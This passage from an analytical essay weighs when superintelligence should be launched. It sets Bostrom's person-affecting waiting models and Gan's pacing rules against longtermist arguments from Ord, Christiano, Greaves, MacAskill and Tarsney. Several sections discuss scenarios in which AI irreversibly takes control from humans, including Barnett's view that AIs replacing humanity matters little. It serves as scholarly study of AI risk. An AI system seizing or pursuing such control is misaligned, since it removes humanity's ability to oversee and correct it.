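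At a rate of 0.76 percent, the threshold in the earlier example falls from 9.8 to 3.0 percent, and the best wait grows from 3.2 to 8.5 years. Bostrom does not make this calculation. In his appendices, he keeps the rate at 1/40 until AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term he leaves undefined) is available, then separately tests a fall to 1/1,400 and a rise to 1/20.

People alive today will be older in eight years, so their death rate will be higher. If it had risen to 0.9 percent by then, the best wait would be 7.7 years, so roughly eight years is a fair estimate for this example.

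The next table applies the waiting rule to other starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait at a 2.5% death rate | Best wait at a 0.76% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | none | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 years | 11.3 years |
| 20% | 20% | 3.2 years | 8.5 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 20% | 7.3 years | 12.6 years |

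The longest waits in the last column are somewhat too long, again because people would age. For waits of several decades, Bostrom's rate may be more accurate.

Counting lives shows why the lower death rate matters so much. In the first year of waiting, the risk falls from 20 percent to 16 percent, which saves about 330 million lives in expectation, while about 62 million people die of other causes. Once the risk is down to 3 percent, another year lowers it by only 0.6 percentage points, which saves about 50 million lives, fewer than the number of people who die of other causes that year.

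Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the same model supports both judgments at either Bostrom's death rate or today's. At Bostrom's rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least about 2 points, and a ten-year delay is not worthwhile even if it removes the risk entirely. At today's rate, a one-year delay needs a cut of about half a point and a ten-year delay needs about 6 points. A ten-year delay that cut the risk by ten points would therefore be worthwhile at today's rate but not at Bostrom's.

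Smaller medical benefits would also lengthen the wait. If superintelligence gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the best wait in the main example would be 8 years even at Bostrom's death rate. But if wars and pandemics added half a percentage point to today's annual death rate, the best wait would fall from 8.5 years to 6.2.

No single wait is best for everyone. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year would want superintelligence launched immediately, while someone with a 0.5 percent chance would prefer to wait about 11 years. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want it sooner than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as some moral views do, would usually favor an earlier launch. Poor people also tend to have fewer years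 left, even though poor countries have younger populations.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

So far a year of life has counted the same whenever it comes. Bostrom also tries a discount rate of 3 percent, which means people care 3 percent less about a year of life for each year they have to wait for it. The 1,400 years then count for about 33 years and the 40 years for about 18, so the highest risk worth taking in a choice between now and never drops from 97 percent to 44 percent.

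Discounting usually lengthens the wait as well. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, discounting raises the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's result changes from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years.

Superintelligence might also make life better, which favors an earlier launch. If each year after launch were twice as good as a year now, with the same 3 percent discount rate, the best wait in the first of those cases would fall from 2.6 years back to zero. Past a certain point, making the future even better hardly changes the best wait. A person who already cares almost entirely about reaching that future wants the best chance of getting there, which can still mean waiting for the risk to fall.

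Risk aversion favors waiting longer. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom models this by valuing each extra year of life slightly less than the one before, with the size of the reduction taken from health economics studies. If life after superintelligence is still assumed to be twice as good and the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 1.1 years when the risk starts at 20 percent and 8.4 years when it starts at 50 percent. The risk at launch would still be about 18 percent in the first case and 21 percent in the second.

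This is a mild form of risk aversion. A person with these preferences would refuse the coin flip if heads doubled their remaining life, but accept it if heads multiplied that by a little over two and a half. Without discounting, the same person would accept a 93 percent chance of death for a chance to live another 1,400 years instead of 40. Preferences about ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to such a choice.

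Some people think about 70 years is a full life and further years add little. Bostrom agrees that this view would justify delaying superintelligence considerably longer, but he rejects it. He suspects it comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that very old people value staying alive, but it is weak evidence about the value of a thousandth year.

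### A short pause once AGI exists

The models above assume that AGI is ready to launch and that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions and divides the future into two phases. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study the real system and use it to help with the research, so he expects rapid progress that gradually tapers off.

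He assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months of a pause, and 25 percent a year for the next 12 months. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and to 2 percent a year after that. On these figures, a pause of 3.6 months removes 30 percent of the risk left when AGI arrives, and a pause of about 16 months removes nearly half.

If AGI is five years away and safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year until then, a launch risk of 20 percent today will fall to about 12 percent by the time AGI arrives. Bostrom finds that the best pause in this case is 3.6 months. It rises to about 1.3 years if the risk is 50 percent today, and to three years if it is 80 percent. Many of his results are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because he assumed progress would slow down at those points. The exact lengths therefore mean little, though the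 results do support a short pause.

If people could also choose when AGI arrives, it would often be best to get there sooner. In the five-year example with a 20 percent risk, the best plan is to have AGI immediately and then pause for about 16 months, launching 3.7 years earlier than planned. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is a person-affecting argument for acceleration, but it depends on safety research being much more productive once AGI exists and on somebody pausing at that point. A company that hurried toward AGI and launched it immediately would lose the safety work of the skipped years and gain only an earlier launch date.

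Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one where the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, and he lists many ways a broader pause could backfire.

Today's death rate makes this problem worse. In a simple version of the five-year example that leaves out discounting, risk aversion and improvements in quality of life, the best pause is about 6 months at a death rate of 2.5 percent and about 17 months at today's rate of 0.76 percent. A company with a good lead might manage a 6-month pause on its own, but a 17-month pause would probably need rivals to cooperate.

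The developer might also not know how dangerous its system is. Bostrom considers seven possible levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, and treats them as equally likely. Researchers test the system each time safety work removes a fifth of the risk. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a test usually catches a 90 percent risk but often misses a 10 percent one.

With tests like these, launching after repeated passes and holding back after failures is better than fixing a date in advance. For most initial levels of risk, the expected delay is short, typically a year or two at most, but it is longer if the system starts out very dangerous. Research on testing is therefore valuable even if it doesn't make the system safer, as long as the people in charge act on the results.

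### Growth against extinction risk

Economists have studied a similar choice in which the benefit is higher income rather than longer life. Bostrom summarizes *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by the economist Chad Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer.

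For example, suppose that while an AI runs, consumption grows by 10 percent a year and the risk of extinction is 1 percent a year. Growth stops when the planner turns the AI off. People value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Running the AI for another year raises consumption in every later year by 10 percent, but it also brings a 1 percent chance of losing all those years, which is as bad as giving up 6 percent of consumption in each. The AI is therefore worth running at first. As people grow richer, they value a year of life at a larger multiple of their consumption, and the planner should stop when the multiple reaches ten.

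If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, that takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, it takes about four and a half years, and the total risk is 4.4 percent. The growth rate and the yearly risk are the same in both cases.

According to Bostrom, Jones found that the planner should accept a much greater total risk if AI also lowers death rates. People who are already rich may have little use for more goods but still want more years of life. The person-affecting case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mostly on medicine. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life should accept much less risk for growth alone.

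Money can also go toward lowering the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) describes Jones's 2024 and 2025 papers as studying how much existential risk faster growth from AI would justify and how much should be spent on reducing that risk. At Clancy's value of $282,000 for a year of life, removing one percentage point of risk would be worth about $113,000 to an American with 40 years left, which is more than the $90,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. That would justify enormous spending if the money did lower the risk by a point.

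### Gan's ceiling and deadline

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model in which nobody knows how productive safety research is. An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. A regulator wants to guarantee that the chance of catastrophe in any month stays within a set limit. Catastrophe here means that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, which might not kill everyone. The regulator also wants to guarantee that no stage of AI development arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

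The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals on AI. The group estimates that, at full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts the chance of catastrophe along the way at 75 percent.

Under one of Gan's pacing rules, the company puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months. It then develops its models at the original speed, a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it needs only an eighth of the total for capability research instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. This rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent. Customers receive nothing until month 30 and lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would otherwise have had over five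 years.

Gan does not weigh the lost services against the lower risk. For people alive now, the benefit of the lower risk would be far larger. If a catastrophe would kill a quarter of humanity, cutting its chance from 75 to 8 percent would save about 1.4 billion lives in expectation. A year's delay would lead to at most about 62 million deaths.

These results depend on how productive safety research is assumed to be. In the central case, a month of safety research at the company's usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger, or about 64 percent over a year. That is faster than the 50 percent a year that Bostrom calls "brisk". Gan based the 8.3 percent figure on a judgment rather than on data, working backward from the AI Futures Project's view that having outside assessors cap each company's risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent.

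The 8 percent result applies when safety research is 69 percent as productive as in the central case, the lowest level at which this rule keeps both promises. In the central case, the chance of catastrophe under this rule would be 2 percent. A version of the rule with seven and a half months of safety research at the start would also keep both promises in that case. Customers would lose less, only 4.1 percent of five-year services, but the risk would be about 8 percent.

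If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the central case, no rule can fulfill both promises. If it achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk, because people would be exposed to dangerous models for longer. Gan finds that in this case, a rule reserving fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

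The starting risk is just as uncertain. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, far below 75. A lower starting risk makes a year's delay less valuable, but if safety research is this productive, the risk would have to be very low before the delay lost more lives than it saved. Reducing a 5 percent chance that everyone dies by 64 percent in one year would save about 260 million lives in expectation, about four times the number of people who die in a year.

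### Consent, grandchildren and other preferences

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, is upset that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a gamble on their behalf.

Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the models assume. If an average person were asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would not answer 95 percent, 20 percent, or even 1 percent, and that most people would find the question absurd. He also thinks that by declaring future generations outside the paper's scope, Bostrom has given himself a way to disown its conclusions later.

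Jan Kulveit made a related objection when commenting on Bostrom's paper at the forum LessWrong. Kulveit argued that existing people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also said that comparing superintelligence to surgery ignores the patient's wishes and treats the decision as one for a utilitarian planner.

Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but can still use an analysis of the risks and benefits. He considers the person-affecting view one part of a more plausible mixture of moral views, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. This is a reasonable defense of doing the calculation, but it does not answer the demand for consent, because a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's life, whereas a patient risks only their own. An 85-year-old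 and a 20-year-old may also have good reasons to want different launch dates, and calculating average life expectancy cannot settle whose wishes should prevail.

Bostrom argues that concern for family can favor either a later or an earlier launch. A grandmother may want a later one for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait, while they may want an earlier one for her sake. He expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. That works for relatives who are already alive, but a woman who hopes to have grandchildren one day has a further reason to avoid extinction, and those grandchildren don't yet exist to want an earlier launch for her.

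The waiting rule can include such wishes without counting future people's own interests. Suppose everyone alive cared as much about humanity's survival as about their own chance of living another 1,400 years. A catastrophe would be twice as bad for them, but an ordinary death during the wait would be no worse. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth of its current level each year, the best wait at today's death rate would grow from 8.5 years to 11.6.

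Nobody knows how strong these wishes are. One commenter on LessWrong pointed to falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. Another replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive lives out their days happily. The same commenter argued that Bostrom's reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments already act more as if they want to benefit their current citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live.

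## The long-run value of arriving sooner

For people alive now, the main harm of delaying AI is that some of them will die before it arrives. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live would also count a second loss. Advanced AI might let civilization spread to other stars and grow enormously, and a year's delay could mean one year less of that larger civilization. Greenblatt considers that loss tiny, and Barnett asked what it was tiny compared to. Whether it is tiny depends mostly on how long the future lasts and how it ends.

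### Astronomical waste

Most starlight goes unused, but an advanced civilization could use it to support people. Bostrom (2003) calls the value lost until then "astronomical waste." His essay of that name estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If they each lived for about a century, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay. The 10²³ lives that Barnett quotes from this essay are therefore the loss from only a century of delay.

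The figure is much larger if computers can run minds. Bostrom assumes that the energy of one star could power 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at once, and each second of delay would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Even on the lower estimate, a year's delay means about 10²¹ fewer lives, or 16 trillion for every person who dies in a year. This seems to make speed more important than almost anything else. Bostrom says the same reasoning applies beyond utilitarianism, to any view that adds up what is good across people and does not discount the future.

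Bostrom nevertheless ranks safety far above speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of space settlement by only years or decades. If a civilization would last a billion years at a constant size, a one-year delay would reduce its value by a billionth. One more percentage point of existential risk would reduce its expected value by a hundredth, as much as a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom puts the equivalent delay at "over 10 million years". He concludes that total utilitarians should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, but that people with a person-affecting view have to balance the two.

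Barnett thinks this argument works for asteroids but not for AI, because AIs that replaced humans might settle the galaxies themselves.

### One part in ten billion

Greenblatt estimates that bringing AI forward by a year increases the resources civilization can reach by one part in 10 billion. The figure goes back to *Astronomical waste* (Christiano, 2013), a blog post named after Bostrom's essay. Christiano's argument relies only on the age of the universe, which is more than 10 billion years. If usable resources were disappearing much faster than one part in 10 billion a year, most of them should be gone already. The losses could have sped up recently, but it would be a strange coincidence if that happened just as humans appeared.

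Astronomers' measurements give a figure about twice as high. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls the region that people can still influence the "affectable universe". Its radius is 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about three times 1/16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. The region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and about three pass out of reach each year.

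The next table compares these figures. The first row uses the yearly loss implied by Bostrom's 10 million years.

| Basis of the estimate | Share of the future lost per year of delay | Delay as costly as one percentage point of existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lifespan of galaxies (Bostrom) | Less than 1 in 1 billion | More than 10 million years |
| Expansion of space (Ord) | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
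| Age of the universe (Christiano, Greenblatt) | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million years |

Bostrom's estimate counts the time the stars go unused, while Ord's counts the galaxies that become unreachable. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years. If civilization lasted a trillion years, losing one year of it would matter less than losing three galaxies.

Much longer delays would be serious. Ord calculates that waiting 100 million years would put about 2 percent of reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20 percent. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be reachable. Slower spacecraft could reach far fewer galaxies even without a delay, but the percentage lost to delay would be nearly the same.

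Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that the three galaxies lost with each year of delay should be judged as a share of all 20 billion. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 5 billion would save four galaxies in expectation, slightly more than arriving a year sooner would. Ord also thinks a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved what civilization did in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

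This answers Barnett's question. Three galaxies are worth far more than anything on Earth today, but far less than even a small change in the chance of reaching the rest. If the catastrophe would leave every galaxy empty, the safety grant that lowers its chance by one in a million is worth about 44 million times as much as the acceleration grant that gains an hour. That comparison leaves out the side effects of both grants and assumes that preventing the catastrophe now makes a lasting difference.

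The loss from delay could also be smaller than these estimates. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains that a boundary like the one Ord describes exists only if the expansion of space keeps accelerating. The evidence for this is good, but Ord does not consider the matter settled. If the expansion stopped accelerating, no galaxy would pass permanently out of reach. Other civilizations might also use galaxies that humans never reach. And delaying AI by a year might delay space travel by less than a year if something else was holding space travel up.

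### How soon and where to

The philosopher Nick Beckstead divided the benefits of an action into three kinds in his 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Proximate benefits are the ordinary, fairly predictable ones. If AI finds a cure for a common form of blindness, the proximate benefit is that patients can see. The second kind is speeding up development. Some of those patients may go back to work, and the economy may reach each later stage slightly earlier. The third kind, a trajectory change, alters the path civilization follows over the very long run, for instance by preventing extinction or changing which values guide it.

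*Speeding up development*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that faster growth might also raise or lower existential risk, and that this effect could matter more than the speed itself.

Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, argued that faster progress only gets humanity to the same destination sooner. In a fuller version of the argument in 2014, he accepted that faster progress is very good for people over the next century, and perhaps the next five, but argued that it does little for their distant descendants because progress must eventually run out.

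Economic growth cannot continue forever. At 2 percent a year, the world economy would be about 10⁸⁶ times its present size in 10,000 years. The Milky Way has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to be worth more than 10¹⁶ of today's world economies. If growth levels off long before then, people living a million years from now will be equally well off whether that happened in the year 5000 or 5001.

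Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People would have had a much better nineteenth century, but the same events would have followed 100 years early.

Some people reply that a richer society can cope better with disasters. Christiano answered that nearly all the dangers that could permanently change the future come from human technology, so faster progress brings the dangers forward almost as much as the solutions. He was more interested in differential progress, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, and guessed that it was about ten times as important as progress in general. He applied this to AI as well, and thought that faster AI progress would hugely benefit people alive now but that understanding where AI was heading was probably more important.

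One reader objected that some dangers, such as an asteroid or a visit from aliens, would come on the same date however advanced humanity was, and that a more advanced civilization might be more likely to survive them. Christiano put the chance of such events below 0.01 percent a year. The reader pointed out that even this could add up to about 10 percent over 1,000 years.

### Two ways for history to end

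Ord's 2024 essay on advancing progress shows that the long-run value of faster progress depends heavily on whether it changes the date when humanity ends. Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, institutions and moral norms all a year ahead of where they would have been. As long as life keeps improving, each later year until humanity ends is then better than it would have been.

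Suppose history has five years left, and the value of life in those years is 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A sixth year would be worth 60.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| One year ahead, same end date | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| One year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 140 |

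If the end date is fixed, people give up a year worth 10 and get one worth 60. The date would be fixed if humanity lasted until the sun burned out or an asteroid struck. If progress brings the end forward, people give up the same year and get nothing. That could happen if humanity eventually used up its resources or invented a weapon that destroyed it. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

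In both cases, people are better off by 10 in each of the first four years. A historian in year 4 would see only benefits from faster progress, even if it was about to bring the end a year sooner. Ord therefore thinks that historical evidence about living standards cannot show whether advancing progress is good overall. He does not argue that it is bad or try to say which kind of ending is more likely.

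However, the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. In the example, advancing progress gains 50 if the end date is fixed and loses 10 if it is movable, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a fixed date is more than one in six. If the extra year at the end were worth a billion times as much as the first year, a chance of one in a billion would be enough. Someone who expects humanity to fill the galaxies if it survives can therefore favor advancement while thinking that humanity will probably destroy itself first. This reasoning applies only if faster progress does not make that destruction more likely.

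Discounting the future can make advancing progress appear good even when it lowers the undiscounted total. In the last row of the table, advancing progress lowers that total from 150 to 140. But if each year counts for 10 percent less than the year before, the gains in the first four years are worth 34.4 and the loss of the fifth year is worth 32.8. Ord finds this defense of advancing progress troubling because it depends on caring less about the people who live at the end.

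Accelerating AI is also different from moving all progress ahead by a year. If AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2036, but laws and safety research advance no faster than before, society has one year less to prepare for the same technology. Ord warns that if advancing all progress were bad but advancing some parts of it were good, advancing the remaining parts would probably be even worse. He mentions that it might be better to delay economic and technological progress and to advance moral and institutional progress.

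### What a plateau changes

An advancement can still be valuable even if progress levels off, as Christiano claims it will. Ord made this point when a reader referred him to Christiano's essays. If civilization spreads to billions of billions of worlds and then stops improving, one more year at that level is still worth a great deal.

Suppose that after reaching 50 in year 5, the value of life stays at 50 for a million years and then ends on a fixed date. Moving everything ahead by a year replaces a year worth 10 with another worth 50, a gain of 40. Lowering the chance of losing that million-year future by one percentage point gains about 500,000. If the plateau lasted 100 million years, lowering the risk would gain 100 times as much, while moving everything ahead by a year would still gain 40. A higher plateau makes both actions more valuable, but a longer one only makes lowering the risk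 more valuable. Ord therefore reads the plateau argument as a reason to rank reducing existential risk even further above progress, not as a reason to think progress has no value.

Without a plateau, the direct effect of acceleration could be much larger than one part in 5 billion. If the value of each year kept growing by 2 percent until a fixed end date, a one-year advance would raise the value of every year, and so the total, by 2 percent. A year's delay would then be about as bad as a two-percentage-point increase in existential risk. The very small estimates therefore depend on growth eventually stopping or becoming extremely slow. That is a reasonable assumption over billions of years, since 2 percent growth would face physical limits within 10,000 years. But someone who expected history to end within a few centuries, while growth was still rapid, should put much more weight on speed.

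### Larger populations

Barnett, who counts AIs as part of the population, suggested that acceleration could itself have a lasting effect by making a very large population with low income per head more likely than a small, rich one.

Total utilitarians might welcome this because extra income usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Suppose a society has 1,000 units of income, a person with one unit has a life barely worth living, scored as zero, and each doubling of income adds one point of wellbeing. Ten people with 100 units each have a total of 66 points, while a hundred people with 10 units each have 332. The total is highest with about 370 people, who each have a little under three units, and falls to zero with 1,000 people, who each have one. Many philosophers see such results as a reason to reject total utilitarianism. Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion"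 for the idea that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members were all very happy.

A large population need not be poor. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) models two opposing effects: more people have to share limited natural resources, but they also produce more new ideas. In the model, a slightly larger population would probably have slightly higher incomes in the long run. If so, even people who care mainly about average living standards could welcome some population growth. But this depends on there being useful ideas left to find. If technology stopped improving in the far future, additional people would only divide the resources further, and Barnett's pairing of large populations with low incomes would be more plausible.

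Having more people or AIs sooner does not by itself lead to a larger population in the long run. If the number of AIs doubles every year until it reaches the limit of the available resources, a one-year head start makes the population twice as large on any date before that point. Afterwards, the population is the same size as it would have been without the head start. It just reaches the limit a year earlier, which is the direct effect of acceleration again.

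Economic models in the tradition of Paul Romer and Chad Jones, in which technology depends on how much research people have done in total, lead to a similar result. Suppose living standards jump after people have lived 100 billion years between them. One billion people would take 100 years to get there, and two billion would take 50. In both cases, people spend 100 billion years of life at the low standard. If history ends on a fixed date, the larger population has more time at the high standard. If history ends after a certain amount of further research, the larger population lives the same total number of years, only sooner.

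Barnett's effect is separate from the gain in time only if acceleration changes how many people or AIs a civilization chooses to support once it could support almost any number. He has suggested that if people now promote the belief that population growth is good, that belief could become permanent. But promoting it doesn't require speeding up AI, and people can build AI quickly to cure diseases or make money without promoting it. Rapid growth in the number of AIs might even lead people to demand limits.

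If the effect were real, it could matter far more than arriving sooner. Suppose a year of acceleration raised the chance of the larger population by one in a million, and that outcome was twice as good as the alternative. The expected gain would be one millionth of the alternative's value, or 5,000 times the one part in 5 billion gained by arriving a year sooner. If acceleration lowered the chance by the same amount, the expected loss would be just as large. Barnett argues that safety researchers, too, need some reason to think that the values they influence now will still matter in the far future.

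## Judging whether an effect on future values will last

Preventing an AI takeover improves the far future only if it changes who holds power, or what they value, for a very long time. Barnett doubts that it would. If AIs will eventually run the world whatever people do now, safety research only postpones the change. A delay of 500 years would matter enormously to the people living in those centuries, but it is one part in two million of a future that lasts a billion years, and a much smaller share of the value if the later civilization fills galaxies.

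Barnett made the objection in February 2026, in an exchange with a commenter named Denkenberger. He had described human extinction caused by AI as a "localized, short-term disaster" because the AIs would carry on without humans. Denkenberger answered that this would be right only if a future run by AIs were worth the same as one run by humans, to within one part in a billion. Barnett replied that Denkenberger was comparing a universe full of humans with a universe full of AIs, but that if humans would lose control later anyway, preventing a takeover now would gain them only some extra time in charge of the Earth. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but pointed out that Barnett's argument needs this to be certain. Even if the chance were 99.9999999 percent, he argued, the stakes in the remaining cases would still be astronomical.

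They disagree about one term in a simple product:

lasting effect of preventing a takeover = chance that the difference persists × difference in value

A safety grant only makes a takeover less likely, so its lasting effect is this product multiplied by the reduction in risk.

Suppose a future run by AIs would be worth half as much as one run by humans. At Denkenberger's one-in-a-billion chance that the effect lasts, preventing a takeover would be worth one two-billionth of the whole future. If 10²³ people could live in that future, that is equivalent to 50 trillion lives, or about 6,000 times the present world population.

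Denkenberger is therefore right that even a tiny chance leaves very large stakes. But the stakes of acceleration are also very large on this scale, since arriving a year sooner gains one part in 5 billion of the future, or 20 trillion lives. Leaving out side effects, the next table compares two grants from earlier examples, one that lowers the chance of a takeover by one in a million and one that brings AI forward by an hour.

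| Chance that the difference persists | Long-run value of the safety grant, compared with the acceleration grant |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11 million times as much |
| 1% | 220,000 times as much |
| 1 in a million | 22 times as much |
| 1 in a billion | One forty-sixth as much |

The grants are equally good when the chance of persistence is about one in 22 million, so a rough estimate is enough for this comparison as long as there is some reason to think the chance is higher. In Denkenberger's most extreme example, the chance is lower.

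Humans might also lose control without losing their influence. Given another 500 years, people could learn to build successors that shared their values, and then hand over power on purpose. Denkenberger allows for this by counting non-biological descendants as part of humanity. For the effect to last, human values would then have to keep influencing whoever is in charge, and that influence could last much longer than rule by biological humans.

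### The washing-out hypothesis

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) discuss a general form of this doubt. Under what they call the washing-out hypothesis, the expected effects of an action may fade so fast that the near-term ones usually matter most.

The hypothesis is about effects that people can foresee. Someone who stops to tie a shoelace may change who meets whom, and so which people exist a thousand years later. The effects never fade in that sense, but nobody has reason to expect the later people to be better or worse off because of them.

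Greaves and MacAskill accept that the hypothesis is true of some decisions, but they think it can be false of actions that affect which "persistent state" the world enters. A persistent state is a condition that the world would probably stay in for an extremely long time after reaching it. If the world might soon settle into one of two such states, and one is much better than the other, an action that changes the odds between them has an effect that lasts as long as the states do.

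Extinction is their clearest example, because humans would almost certainly not evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent AI might be another. Such an AI would not age, could copy itself as easily as people copy software, and could watch all of society for threats. Its rule might last equally long whether it seized power or a dictator handed it power.

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and guess that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. In their most cautious case, humanity never leaves Earth, lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, and has 10¹⁴ people still to come. Even then, $100 of safety spending does as much good as saving 100 lives, about 4,000 times as much as $100 of mosquito nets, which saves about 0.025. But the estimate treats the catastrophe as permanent and at least as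 bad as extinction. The nets would be better if the chance that the effect lasts, multiplied by the difference in value as a fraction of the loss from extinction, were below roughly one in 4,000. With their main estimate of 10²⁴ future people, that threshold falls to about one in 40 trillion.

Even human extinction might not permanently end civilization on Earth. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the far future, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilization if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He also gives about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If these replacements would be as good as humanity, he thinks preventing extinction might be worth about 75 percent less than it first appears.

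### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney works out how slowly an effect must fade for the far future to matter most. He considers actions that try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. The action must make that state more likely, and the state must be much better than the alternative. Both states must also last. If a law would have passed 50 years later anyway, passing it now gains only 50 years.

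Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. A health grant gives people in poor countries a total of about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. A safety grant raises the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years. After that, outside events may erase the difference the safety grant made to the future. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilization it saved, or a new civilization could arise in the scenario where humanity died out without the grant.

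If erasing events happen at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The value of the safety grant is then

p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the grant raises the chance of surviving the first thousand years, V(t) is the value of civilization in year t after that, and the integral adds up this value over all the later years in which civilization could exist.

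Tarsney deliberately chooses inputs unfavorable to the safety grant. He supposes that if everyone on Earth worked on humanity's survival for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by only one percentage point. The proportional share of that increase for $1 million makes p 2 in 100 trillion. In one version of the model, humanity starts settling other stars in a thousand years, spreads at a tenth the speed of light and supports 300 million people around each star. In the other, people stay on Earth and civilization produces as much value each year as it does now.

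The table gives the value of the safety grant when the health grant is worth 1.

| Erasing events per year | Average time until the first | Value if humanity settles space | Value if humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.012 |
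| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, the safety grant is better if events that erase its effect happen less often than about once in 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, those events must happen less often than once in 83 million years. The rate matters so much with space settlement because an effect that lasts ten times as long also reaches up to a thousand times as many stars, which can make the grant 10,000 times as valuable.

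The Earth result depends heavily on the cautious inputs. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in 10 billion, and civilization eventually produced 100 times as much value as it does today, Tarsney finds that the safety grant would still be the better choice even with an erasing event every 170 years.

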